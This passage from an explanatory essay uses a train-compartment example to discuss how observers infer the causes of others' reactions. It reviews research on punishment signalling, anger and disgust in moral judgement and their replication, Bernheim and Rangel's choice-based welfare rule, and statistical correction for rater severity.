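In the conductor example, the second and third observers began with the same uncertainty about the conductor and saw the same event, but ended up leaning in opposite directions. Neither made a mistake in reasoning. Radkani and colleagues give the example of universities that suspended student protesters in 2024. Some people concluded that the protests had broken the rules of safe and respectful behaviour, while others concluded that university leaders were biased against the students' cause.

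The fourth experiment tested whether more evidence would make people's beliefs more similar. Participants saw an authority harshly punish daxing on four consecutive days. One group of 57 initially believed that daxing was wrong. Another group of 52 was unsure whether daxing was wrong but believed that the authority cared about justice. After four punishments, the two groups' average ratings of wrongness were only 0.05 of a point apart, and their ratings of the authority's concern for justice were 0.3 apart.

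A third group, of 56 people, began by believing that daxing was harmless. After the same four punishments, this group still differed from the first by 2 points on how wrong daxing was. The same evidence had also moved the two groups about 1.7 points apart on whether the authority cared about justice, although both had started out unsure.

The stories were artificial and all the participants were in the United States, but there is similar evidence about real behaviour. Radkani and Saxe cite a study of young people's attitudes to sharing music files illegally. When the penalties were more severe, those who had never done it thought worse of it, but those who had done it thought it less unethical.

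Two observers on a train could disagree about a passenger who scowls when someone opens a window. An observer who thinks people should ask first will see a reasonable person objecting to rudeness, while one who thinks the window is the business of whoever opens it will see a bad-tempered passenger. If the passenger scowls whenever someone opens a window, both observers may become more confident in their own interpretation.

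### Reactions meant for an audience

The passenger may also know that the observer is watching. *Modeling punishment as a rational communicative social action* (Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2022) adds this possibility to its model of punishment. The added term in the punisher's utility is how much they care about their reputation multiplied by the probability that the audience will form the impression they want. To estimate that probability, the punisher must imagine how the audience will interpret each response.

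The model predicts, surprisingly, that people who want to seem unselfish will become less willing to punish when they are paid a little for it, because the payment makes them look greedy. Research by Tage Rai, which the paper discusses, found that a small reward did make people less likely to punish someone who had treated a stranger unfairly. In an imagined case of insider trading, a very large reward restored their willingness. Other researchers found that people punished more often, and paid more to do so, when they were being watched by someone who would later decide whether to trust them with money. They punished less if they had already had a chance to show generosity by helping someone.

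Radkani and colleagues chose the model's settings to reproduce these patterns instead of fitting the settings systematically, so the match shows only that one model can produce all the patterns. But the experiments themselves show that an audience changes how people respond to wrongdoing. A passenger who glances at the observer before scowling may be looking for support, and one who smiles politely may be hiding annoyance because the observer is watching.

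### What anger reveals about a norm

Many psychologists think emotions arise from appraisals, which are a person's evaluations of an event. In this view, someone who is sad thinks something undesirable has happened, and someone who is angry may also think it broke a norm. An observer can infer the appraisal from the emotion, although even a sincere display of emotion can be about several things.

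*Emotions as signals of normative conduct* (Hareli, Moran-Amir and colleagues) found that people were better at working out a group's norm when the group responded to a breach with anger than with sadness or no emotion. *A cross-cultural study on emotion expression and the learning of social norms* (Hareli, Kafetsios and Hess, 2015) repeated the experiment with 1,135 people in Germany, Greece, Israel and the United States. Participants saw three photographs of a tea ceremony, for eight seconds each. In one version, the first two drinkers held the cup with both hands while the others looked on neutrally. The third drinker held it with one hand, and the onlookers looked angry, sad or neutral.

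On a scale from 0 to 6, participants rated how far the onlookers thought the last drinker had broken a norm. The average rating was 3.8 when the onlookers looked angry, 3.2 when they looked sad and 2.2 when they looked neutral. Participants were also more likely to identify the norm if they saw more anger in the faces, even when the expressions were meant to be sad or neutral.

Many participants still couldn't say what the norm was. Across all the expressions, 48 per cent of Germans described it correctly, compared with 30 per cent of Israelis, 29 per cent of Americans and 15 per cent of Greeks. The Greek participants also took sadness as a sign of a breach about as often as they did anger. These national differences are hard to interpret, because the Israelis took part in a laboratory and the others online, and recruitment methods also differed. But the results suggest that people can tell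 from anger that something is wrong more easily than they can tell what it is.

The kind of negative emotion a person shows may help identify what they object to. *Emotions as guardians of group norms* (2019) reports three studies in which angry faces suggested to observers that somebody had violated another person's autonomy, while disgusted faces suggested a violation of purity. A passenger who looks angry may therefore object to the actor's failure to ask, while one who looks disgusted may have noticed a smell from outside.

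The tea ceremony was easier to interpret than the train compartment, where the observer sees only one person react to one act. At the ceremony, participants had seen the onlookers stay calm while two people drank in the usual way, and then saw the onlookers react together. A general bad temper couldn't easily explain that pattern.

### Predicting how someone will react

Another way to interpret a scowl is to ask how most people would have felt. Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues studied how observers make such predictions about contestants on a British television game show (*Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, 2023). Two players each secretly choose whether to split or steal a pot of money. If both split, they share it equally. If only one steals, that player gets everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything.

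Suppose Arthur and Bella each promise to split a pot of $100,000. When both keep their promise, people expect Arthur to feel joy, relief and gratitude. If Arthur splits the pot and Bella steals it, they expect him to feel disappointment, envy and contempt. Houlihan and colleagues asked people to predict 20 emotions in situations like these and built a model of how people make these predictions.

The model uses the player's choice to infer what the player wanted and expected. Besides money, players may care about getting less than the other person, getting more than a fair share, and what the audience will think of them. The model then assesses how good the result was given what the player wanted, how far it differed from what the player expected, and how it compares with what would have happened if either player had chosen differently. Finally, it converts these comparisons into emotions,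 using patterns learned from people's predictions.

The model couldn't properly reproduce people's predictions of guilt when it no longer inferred why the player had acted, and it couldn't reproduce their predictions of embarrassment and envy when social concerns were removed. Houlihan and colleagues compared the model only with other people's predictions. They didn't test whether the model or those predictions matched what contestants felt, and they note that people make systematic errors when they predict emotions.

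The observer can compare the scowl with a prediction of this kind. If the air is mild and most people would barely notice it, a furious reaction suggests either an unusual dislike of draughts or a short temper. The model can adjust for what a particular player wants and expects, and people also adjusted their predictions when given information about individual players. But wanting something badly isn't the same as being easily upset, so an observer who explained every strong reaction by a strong preference would overestimate how much irritable people want things.

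### Working backwards from praise and blame

People also put their reactions into words. If the passenger later tells a friend that the actor was to blame for their stiff neck, the friend can draw conclusions about a journey they never saw. In *Inference from social evaluation*, Davis, Allen and colleagues tested how well people can reconstruct events from such remarks.

In one story, Andrew does a group assignment with Amanda and George, and they fail. Andrew blames George more than Amanda. Suppose it is equally likely beforehand that George or Amanda made little effort, and that Andrew would blame George more with probability 0.8 if it was George and 0.3 if it was Amanda. The probability that George was the one who made little effort is then

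(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.73.

Fifty people read 15 stories in which someone blamed one person more than another. They had to infer which person was more able to help, had made less effort, had known more, had meant harm or was the closer friend. In one story, two football players both trod on a teammate who had fallen over, and participants inferred that the one who got more blame had done it on purpose. On average, they gave the answer the researchers expected in 13.2 of the 15 stories.

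In a further experiment that allowed finer distinctions, another 50 people saw maps of a worker's route from home to the office, with a stop to buy coffee for a colleague, and rated how much praise the worker deserved. In one example, the route took 23 units of effort and going straight to work would have taken 13, so the favour took an extra 10. This extra effort predicted average praise better than total effort did, with a correlation of 0.92 compared with 0.68.

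The researchers then told 50 new participants how much praise a worker had received and asked which of two routes the worker had probably taken. In one pair, the routes required the same total effort, but only one involved a detour for the coffee. When participants were told that the worker had received high praise, they thought the detour was more likely. They seemed to base this judgement on what they themselves would have praised.

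These inferences depend on who gives the praise or blame. Praise from a colleague who gushes over every cup of coffee provides little evidence about the route. Comparisons are more robust, because someone who blames everybody is harsh on both George and Amanda but can still blame George more. But a comparison doesn't correct for a grudge against George in particular. On the train, an observer who hears only that the passenger is annoyed with the actor would learn less than one who hears that the passenger blames the actor more than the railway for the cold.

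### When the actor is angry

The actor's emotions can mislead an observer too. Suppose the actor ends a heated telephone call and shoves the window open, knowing that the passenger opposite minds draughts. In the earlier example, two actors in ten were spiteful, five were indifferent, and three cared enough about the passenger to keep the window closed. A calm actor who opens the window can't be one of those three. But if anger would make any of the ten open it, an observer who knows that the actor was angry learns nothing from the act about which kind of person they are, and the probability that they are normally considerate stays at 0.3.

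An observer who can't tell whether the actor was angry, but thinks one actor in five is, should put that probability at about 0.08. The passenger is just as cold in every case. The actor's anger affects what the act shows about their character, and perhaps how much to blame them, but it doesn't make the act appropriate.

Anger also makes it harder to say what the actor really prefers. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) offers a rule for people whose choices change with the circumstances. It treats one option as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, across all situations where their choices count as a guide to their welfare.

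Suppose the actor makes these choices at different times:

| Available positions | Choice when calm | Choice when angry | Result of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| An inch open or closed | An inch | An inch | An inch is better |
| An inch open or fully open | An inch | Fully open | No ranking |
| Closed or fully open | Closed | Fully open | No ranking |

This works like a Pareto test that treats the calm actor and the angry actor as two people who must both agree. Bernheim and Rangel prove that the two tests give the same results if the person chooses consistently in each condition and could face any set of options in any condition. They also prove that the rule never ranks one option above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first.

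The rule never overrules a choice that counts, so if the choices the actor made while angry count, it can't class opening the window fully as a mistake. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that the rule may rank very few options when choices conflict badly. An observer who hoped to learn what the actor really wanted learns only that they prefer opening the window an inch to not opening it at all.

Excluding the angry choices would give a complete ranking, but it requires a reason. Bernheim and Rangel would exclude a choice if the person had misunderstood the options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know the traffic comes from the right. An angry choice could be excluded for the same reason if the actor was too angry to notice the passenger's scarf, but not if they saw the scarf and opened the window because of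 it.

Anger might be part of the outcome of a choice rather than a condition under which the choice is made. Bernheim and Rangel treat hunger this way, since a meal is a different experience for someone who is hungry, and they allow for moods to be treated the same way. An angry person may feel hot and enjoy the cold air more, so "fully open when angry, an inch when calm" could be a consistent preference.

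Bernheim and Rangel suggest deciding such cases by imagining that somebody else makes the choice. Whatever belongs to the experience stays the same, just as a car is red whoever picks it. If the conductor opened the window, the actor would still enjoy the cool air on a flushed face but would lose the satisfaction of shoving the window open. The cool air is therefore part of the outcome, and the urge to shove the window is a condition of choice. They accept that people may distinguish outcomes from conditions of choice differently.

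If the actor says, once calm, that the calm choices are the real ones, that doesn't settle which choices reflect the actor's preferences. The actor is also in a particular mood when saying this, so giving the statement priority assumes what the observer wanted to find out. Counting how often the actor makes each choice also has problems, because the actor may usually be calm, but an unusual condition sometimes helps people choose well. For instance, someone who usually gives way to others might ask for fresh air only when annoyed.

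The economist Robert Sugden has criticised much of this field for assuming that mistakes distort the true preferences of an inner rational self. An observer who treats a person's calm self as the real one makes a similar assumption. Thoma (2021) argues that Bernheim and Rangel's approach survives the criticism if one rethinks the moral basis of measuring welfare. Bernheim writes in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* that he no longer fully agrees with all his earlier positions.

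### Telling the explanations apart

An observer who can gather more evidence might first watch the passenger on other journeys. This helps separate temperament from a passing mood, since a passenger who scowled only because of a bad morning will probably look happier the next day. It also helps identify some of the four kinds of passenger. Someone who scowls at nine out of ten open windows probably minds draughts and is irritable, while someone who scowls at one in twenty probably does not mind draughts and is not irritable.

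Calm passengers who mind draughts and irritable passengers who don't both scowl at six open windows in ten, so the observer can't tell them apart by their reactions to windows, however many he sees. There are 280 of the first kind for every 180 of the second, so the probability that a passenger of one of these kinds minds draughts stays at about 0.61. This is a milder version of the difficulty of separating people's preferences from their irrationality. To tell which kind a passenger is, the observer needs to see the passenger react to something else.

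Harmless acts are useful for this. Suppose another traveller quietly unfolds a newspaper, and irritable people scowl at this with probability 0.6 and calm people with probability 0.05, whatever they think of draughts. If the passenger has already scowled at the window, the probability that they mind draughts changes as follows:

| Further evidence | Probability that the passenger minds draughts |
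|---|---|
| None | 0.68 |
| Scowls at the newspaper | 0.53 |
| Ignores the newspaper | 0.76 |
| Ignores three harmless acts | 0.86 |

The observer has to be right that the acts are harmless to this passenger, who might hate the rustle of newspapers. Closing the window is a more direct test. If the scowl disappears, the draught was probably the cause. If it stays, something else is bothering the passenger, though one who resents not being asked may go on scowling after the draught stops.

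The observer can also look at how other people react to the open window. If three unrelated passengers all scowl at it, it is unlikely that all three are simply irritable people. If three in ten passengers are irritable, the chance of that is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 3 per cent. They are more likely to be scowling because of the draught or because nobody asked them before opening the window. This reasoning requires their reactions to be independent. A two-hour delay could have put the whole carriage in a bad mood, and people may frown because they see others frowning.

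Agreement among the other passengers shows more about the act and the local custom than about the person opposite. If everyone else looks content, opening windows is probably acceptable on this line, and the passenger's scowl is unusual. But the scowl would be unusual whether it came from a bad temper or from neuralgia, and the others' contentment can't show which.

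## Emotion and temperament in the observer

Suppose a two-hour delay has left the observer in the corner seat fuming. The actor opens the window, and the observer feels a surge of anger and concludes that the actor was rude. If the sight of the open window caused the anger, the anger may be evidence about the act. If the delay caused it, the anger is an incidental emotion, which means its cause has nothing to do with the action the observer is judging, so it can't be evidence about that action.

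### Anger as evidence

Some philosophers think that emotion can be a way of perceiving wrongness. Anger at a cruel remark is then a bit like seeing that a wall is red. It comes immediately, without reasoning, and it can register details that the observer could not list, such as a smirk. The idea belongs to sentimentalism, a tradition going back to David Hume that bases moral judgement on feeling. *Does Disgust Influence Moral Judgment?* (May, 2014) discusses a strong modern version by Jesse Prinz, who holds that we can come to believe something is wrong simply by having a negative emotion towards it.

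Opponents reply that we can ask people to justify their anger, but not their perception of the colour red. If the observer justifies the anger by pointing to the passenger's shiver, the shiver is the evidence, and the anger at most drew attention to it. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argues that people need independent confirmation to be justified in their moral beliefs, because emotions can distort those beliefs. Joshua Greene thinks that emotional reactions underlie many judgements that condemn an act whatever its consequences, and that this is a reason to distrust those judgements.

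The reply about the shiver works only if the observer has noticed everything the anger responds to. An observer who is angry without knowing why may still have learned something, provided their anger has been a reliable guide before. Suppose the observer thinks the act is equally likely to have been appropriate or inappropriate, and gets angry at 60 per cent of inappropriate acts and 10 per cent of appropriate ones. Anger then raises the probability that the act was inappropriate from 0.5 to 0.86. But if the delay alone would have made the observer angry half the time, anger raises the probability only to 0.59. An observer who knows that the delay caused all the anger should stay at 0.5.

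Feelings may also matter less to moral judgement than sentimentalists suppose. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, describe an experiment with dilemmas in which somebody could prevent serious harm only by committing incest. Participants' beliefs about which choice would do the least harm predicted their answers better than whether they felt more disgust at the incest or more sympathy for the potential victims.

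Both sides have relied on experiments on incidental disgust. Prinz took them to show that a feeling can be enough to produce a moral judgement, while Greene and Sinnott-Armstrong took them to show that an irrelevant feeling can corrupt one. If the effect is tiny, both arguments lose much of their support.

### Disgust from another source

Disgust provides a cleaner test than anger. Landy and Goodwin explain that people are usually angry because they think somebody has done wrong, whereas rotting food can disgust them without any thought of wrongdoing.

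Wheatley and Haidt (2005), in *Hypnotic Disgust Makes Moral Judgments More Severe*, hypnotised people to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read an ordinary word ("take" for some, "often" for others). Participants rated wrongdoing more harshly when the description contained their word. One story was about Dan, a student who chooses discussion topics that will interest both students and professors. On a scale from 0 ("not at all morally wrong") to 100 ("extremely morally wrong"), Dan's average rating was 2.7 without the trigger word and 14 with it. Some participants who had felt disgust explained that Dan seemed to be "up to something".

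Schnall, Haidt and colleagues (2008), in *Disgust as embodied moral judgment*, induced disgust in four other ways: a foul smell, a filthy desk, a memory of something disgusting, and a film clip of a drug addict searching a filthy toilet. In the smell experiment, people rated four acts on a seven-point scale, with lower numbers meaning stronger condemnation. The average rating was 3.75 in clean air, 3.15 with a mild smell and 3.18 with a strong one. In the other three experiments, only people who paid close attention to their own bodily sensations judged more harshly when disgusted.

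*Scents of right and wrong* outlines one explanation, which is that people sometimes mistake a feeling they already have for a reaction to whatever they are judging, especially if they haven't noticed where the feeling came from. An observer who doesn't notice a faint smell of drains in the compartment might mistake slight nausea for disapproval of the actor. If the smell were overpowering, the observer would probably blame the drains for the nausea. Schnall and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the failure of a pilot test in which participants plunged an arm into something slimy.

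May doubts that these results show much. In the second hypnosis experiment, disgust made a statistically significant difference to the ratings of only one of seven stories. In the smell experiment, the mild smell made a difference for two of the four acts and the strong smell for one. No experiment showed that disgust typically turned "acceptable" into "wrong", and even with the trigger word, Dan's rating of 14 was near the harmless end of the scale. May compares the effect to that of changing the font. In another study, ratings of wrongness averaged 7.54 out of 10 when a story was suddenly easier to read than the ones before it, and 8.70 when it was suddenly harder.

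### How large the effect of disgust looks now

Landy and Goodwin combined 50 experiments, 19 of them unpublished, and found that disgust made judgements harsher by an average of 0.11 standard deviations, the usual unit for how much people's ratings vary. The average was 0.17 in the published experiments and 0.03 in the unpublished ones.

The small published studies tended to report the largest effects, as one would expect if researchers left small studies with disappointing results unpublished. A standard correction adds hypothetical missing studies until the results are symmetrical. Here it added ten, and the average effect for the published studies fell from 0.17 to −0.01. The correction is partly guesswork, but the unpublished studies that Landy and Goodwin did find suggest a similar conclusion.

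Landy and Goodwin treat 0.11 as an upper limit because some participants may have started to disapprove of someone before they read the stories. Those at the filthy desk may have been annoyed with the experimenter for giving them such a place to work, and those who watched the film may have disapproved of the drug addict.

Schnall and colleagues replied in *Landy and Goodwin (2015) Confirmed Most of Our Findings Then Drew the Wrong Conclusions*. They suggested that tastes have an especially strong effect, and Landy and Goodwin had also found larger effects for tastes and smells than for pictures. Much of the evidence about taste came from one experiment by Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz. They analysed the judgements of 54 people who had drunk a bitter herbal drink, fruit punch or water. The bitter drink made judgements harsher by more than one standard deviation.

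*Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment* (Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment in 11 studies with 1,137 people. On average, participants rated the bitter drink 5.8 out of 7 for disgust. But their ratings of wrongness averaged 70.7 out of 100 after the bitter drink, 68.9 after water and 71.3 after punch.

| Evidence | Effect of disgust, in standard deviations |
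|---|---|
| Landy and Goodwin, all 50 experiments | 0.11 |
| Published experiments only | 0.17 |
| Published experiments, after correction | −0.01 |
| Original bitter-drink study, compared with water | 1.12 |
| Ghelfi and colleagues, compared with water | 0.10 |
| Original bitter-drink study, compared with punch | 1.28 |
| Ghelfi and colleagues, compared with punch | −0.05 |

One result favoured the theory. Among participants who hadn't guessed the purpose of the study, ratings averaged 72.4 after the bitter drink and 67.9 after water, a statistically significant difference. But they averaged 72.2 after the punch, so disgust can hardly be the explanation. Perhaps any drink with a strong flavour has a slight effect.

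Other large studies have also found little effect of disgust on moral judgment. Johnson, Wortman and colleagues (2016), in *The Effects of Disgust on Moral Judgments*, tested 1,412 people and found no direct effect, and no sign that the effect depended on how closely people attended to their bodies. *Incidental disgust does not cause moral condemnation of neutral actions* reports experiments with 87 and 510 people in which disgust did not affect ratings of innocent acts like Dan's. The second experiment also found no effect on ratings of wrong acts. Any effect may not be specific to disgust. In *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox (2016) had people put a hand in imitation vomit, ice water or water at room temperature, and those with a hand in ice water judged most severely.

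The main evidence on the other side is *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality*, a newer review in which Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini (2025) estimated the effect of temporary disgust at 0.30 standard deviations. They included only peer-reviewed studies, and the multi-laboratory replication is not among them. They also counted some outcomes that are not judgements of an act, such as attitudes to other groups and willingness to trust people. They found no clear publication bias, but their tests combined the experiments with studies of people's lasting sensitivity to disgust. The experiments' results also varied widely, so some methods may work better than the average suggests.

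Overall, the evidence suggests that disgust makes ratings harsher by between zero and about a tenth of a standard deviation. With an effect of 0.11, a randomly chosen disgusted person would give a harsher rating than a randomly chosen undisgusted person about 53 times in 100. A bad smell in the compartment is therefore a poor explanation for a strongly worded complaint about the actor.

### Anger and blame

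Anger might have more influence, since it largely involves blaming people. In 1998, Lerner, Goldberg and Tetlock made some participants angry with a film clip and then asked them to judge people in unrelated cases. The anger made their judgements more punitive, but less so if they expected to have to justify their answers. It might therefore help an observer who is still cross about the delay to imagine explaining the verdict to the other passengers.

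Landy and Goodwin describe another experiment, in which an irritating noise made people judge harm and unfairness more harshly but did not affect their judgements of "purity" offences, such as sexual taboos. The sound of someone vomiting made people harsher about purity offences but not about harm or unfairness. If this is right, an angry observer in the compartment is more likely to misjudge the actor than a disgusted one, because a draught is a harm rather than a purity offence.

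These two experiments don't establish how much incidental anger affects blame. The original bitter-drink study found an effect eleven times as large as the replication did, so a striking result from a single laboratory is a poor guide to an effect's size. Anger is also hard to separate from opinions about wrongdoing. A film about an injustice may make people think about punishment as well as anger them, and people made to listen to an irritating noise may resent the experimenter. It seems reasonable to expect incidental anger to have some effect on blame, but the size of that effect is much less certain than the size of the effect of disgust.

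### Observers who are always harsher

Moods are temporary, but some people judge more harshly than others throughout their lives. The best-studied trait is disgust sensitivity, or how easily and strongly a person feels disgust. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2022), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, combined 512 results from 72,443 people and found a correlation of 0.23 between disgust sensitivity and harsher moral judgement. This is a modest relationship, in which disgust sensitivity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in how harshly people judge. Salvo and colleagues' figure for the trait, 0.54 standard deviations, is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.26.

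Trait anger is a tendency to become angry often and intensely. People sensitive to injustice readily notice unfairness and find it hard to put out of their minds. Either trait could plausibly make an observer judge more harshly, though the figure of 0.23 applies only to disgust. In *Reevaluating Moral Disgust*, Landy and Piazza report four studies in which sensitivity to many other feelings, as well as disgust, predicted people's moral judgements. Disgust sensitivity also predicted judgements unrelated to morality, so some people may simply react strongly to most things.

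A correlation between a trait such as disgust sensitivity and moral judgement doesn't show that the feeling causes the judgement. Landy and Goodwin point out that people often encounter disgusting things because someone else has broken a rule, for example by not cleaning up after a dog. People who are strict about rules may notice such things more, and so feel disgusted more often. Political conservatism is associated with both disgust sensitivity and, in some circumstances, a more punitive outlook, so it could also produce a correlation between them. Emotion Researcher's *Four Unwarranted Assumptions about the Role of Emotion in Moral Judgment* warns against inferring the effects of a passing emotion from those of the trait, because there is very little evidence that the two affect moral judgement in comparable ways.

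Even if the trait causes the harshness, the harsh observer isn't necessarily wrong. Suppose an observer who is very sensitive to injustice rates the open window 7 out of 10 for inappropriateness, and an easy-going one rates it 3. The sensitive observer may be exaggerating a trivial matter, or may have noticed something the other missed, such as that the actor never looked at the passenger opposite. The correlation between the trait and harshness would be the same in either case. Some other measure of how inappropriate the act was would be needed to tell which observer is mistaken.

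### Separating the act from the rater

It is still possible to correct for differences between observers if several of them judge several of the same acts. A simple model is

rating = inappropriateness of the act + severity of the rater + noise.

Severity is what a rater adds to every act, and noise covers passing moods, slips and anything else that doesn't follow a pattern. Suppose three raters score three acts from 0 for "perfectly appropriate" to 10 for "extremely inappropriate":

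| | Opens window an inch | Opens window fully | Opens window fully on a passenger with a turned-up collar | Rater's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Ben | 2 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Chloe | 6 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Act's average | 3 | 5 | 7 | 5 |

The overall average is 5. We define a rater's severity as their average minus the overall average, which gives −2 for Anna, 0 for Ben and 2 for Chloe. The estimates for the acts are their averages, 3, 5 and 7. Adding Chloe's severity to the estimate for the first act predicts a rating of 5, but she gave 6, so the noise in that rating was 1. The model fits Anna's ratings exactly and misses two of Ben's and two of Chloe's by 1 each.

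With only nine ratings, the estimates are rough. The gap of 2 between neighbouring acts could easily be due to chance, but the gap of 4 between the first and last acts probably isn't.

When everyone rates every act, the plain averages already give the ranking. The correction is more useful when people have judged different acts. Suppose only Anna saw the actor open the window on the passenger with the turned-up collar, and only Chloe saw someone open a window an inch. Their ratings of 5 and 6 would make the second act look worse. If we know from other acts that Anna's severity is −2 and Chloe's is 2, the corrected ratings are 7 and 4, and the first act looks worse.

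We can compare two raters only if they have judged some of the same acts or are connected through other raters. For example, if Anna and Ben have rated some of the same acts, and so have Ben and Chloe, we can compare Anna with Chloe. Without such a connection, a high rating could mean either a bad act or a severe rater. When a lone observer judges a single act, we can't tell from the rating which it is.

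The model treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 7 to 8, which may not be true. It makes even less sense for ratings in words, such as "somewhat inappropriate". The many-facet Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, deals with this by estimating the steps as well. For any two neighbouring categories,

ln(probability of the harsher category / probability of the milder one) = act + severity − step.

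If the act and the step are both at 1 and the rater's severity is 0, the right-hand side is 0, so the two categories are equally likely. For a rater with a severity of 1, the harsher category is e (about 2.7) times as likely as the milder one. The steps can be different sizes, so the categories only have to be in order.

### Where "acceptable" begins

The figures for Anna, Ben and Chloe depend on the assumption that severities average zero. If all three are in fact 3 points harsher than assumed, their severities are 1, 3 and 5, and the acts are at 0, 2 and 4 instead of 3, 5 and 7.

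| | Severities average 0 | All severities 3 higher |
|---|---|---|
| Anna, Ben, Chloe | −2, 0, 2 | 1, 3, 5 |
| The three acts | 3, 5, 7 | 0, 2, 4 |
| Predicted rating by Anna of the first act | 1 | 1 |
| Predicted rating by Chloe of the third act | 9 | 9 |

Both versions give the same predictions, so more ratings by these people could not show which is right. The acts are also in the same order and the same distance apart. But if an act is acceptable when its inappropriateness is below 2.5, all three acts are unacceptable in the first version, while only opening the window on the passenger with the turned-up collar is unacceptable in the second. The ratings show which act is worse and by how much, but not where "acceptable" begins. The Rasch model has the same problem, because adding a constant to every severity and subtracting it from every act leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

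Asking raters where the line is doesn't avoid this, since a severe rater may draw a strict line. May doubts that the scales in these experiments have a real midpoint, and suggests calibrating them with clear cases. For example, raters could also judge an act that everybody considers just about acceptable, and their rating of it could mark the line. The observer would have to assume that everybody is right about that act.

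Setting the average severity to zero assumes that the typical rater is neither too harsh nor too lenient. This is fairly reasonable if the aim is to find out what the group considers appropriate, but not if the observer wants to know whether the group as a whole is too strict. Paying raters to match one another also serves the first aim, because it gets them to report the group's view instead of their own.

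### When the correction fails

In the model, a severe rater is equally severe about everything, but people also differ in what they object to. Liuzza, Olofsson and colleagues (2019), in *Body Odor Disgust Sensitivity Predicts Moral Harshness Toward Moral Violations of Purity*, studied 632 people and found that those more disgusted by body odours judged purity offences more harshly. On a train, such a person might object much more to a smelly lunch than to an open window. Suppose one rater gives the lunch 8 and the window 2, and another gives the lunch 2 and the window 8. Both raters average 5, and so do both acts. The model would therefore rank the raters as equally severe and the acts as equally bad, even though each rater considers one act much worse than the other.

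Recruiting more people doesn't help. If seven in ten raters are of the first kind, the lunch averages 6.2 and the window 3.8. If only three in ten are, the averages are reversed, so the ranking depends on who was asked. The model's predictions miss every rating by 3 points, which should alert the observer to a problem. If each rater judged the same acts again on another day and the errors came out the same, they would reflect a real difference in what people object to, and the observer should report the two groups separately.

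Raters may also differ in how widely they spread their ratings. Chloe's range from 6 to 8 and Ben's from 2 to 8. Someone who reacts strongly to everything may rate bad acts lower than others do and good acts higher. Subtracting a constant from that person's ratings would correct one end of the scale but make the other less accurate.

A mood that everybody shares is harder to detect. If the delay made all three raters add 2 points to every act, the order would survive and the zero point would shift. But suppose the raters saw the window open fully just after the announcement of the delay, and judged the other two acts on a calmer day. If each of them added 3 points because of the announcement, the ratings in the middle column would become 6, 8 and 10:

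| | Opens window an inch | Opens window fully | Opens window fully on a passenger with a turned-up collar |
|---|---|---|---|
| True order, by the original estimates | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Estimates after the shared mood | 3 | 8 | 7 |

Opening the window fully now looks worse than opening it fully when a passenger has turned up their collar. The severities are still −2, 0 and 2 and the model's errors are unchanged, so the mistake can't be detected from the ratings. Having different people judge each act on different days would expose it. A shift of 3 points out of 10 is probably exaggerated, at least for disgust. In the replication of the bitter-drink study, average ratings after the bitter drink were within 2 points of those after water or punch on a 100-point scale.

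A prejudice can affect ratings more than a mood does, and for longer. If all three raters dislike teenagers and add 2 points to anything a teenager does, the model will treat those points as part of the act's rating, and having the raters repeat the task on a calmer day won't remove them. Researchers can test for this by describing the same act to two groups of raters and changing only the actor's age. If the ratings differ, age affected the judgement. The raters might defend the difference, perhaps because they think young people should give way to older ones, and researchers can't tell from the ratings whether that is a prejudice or part of the custom.
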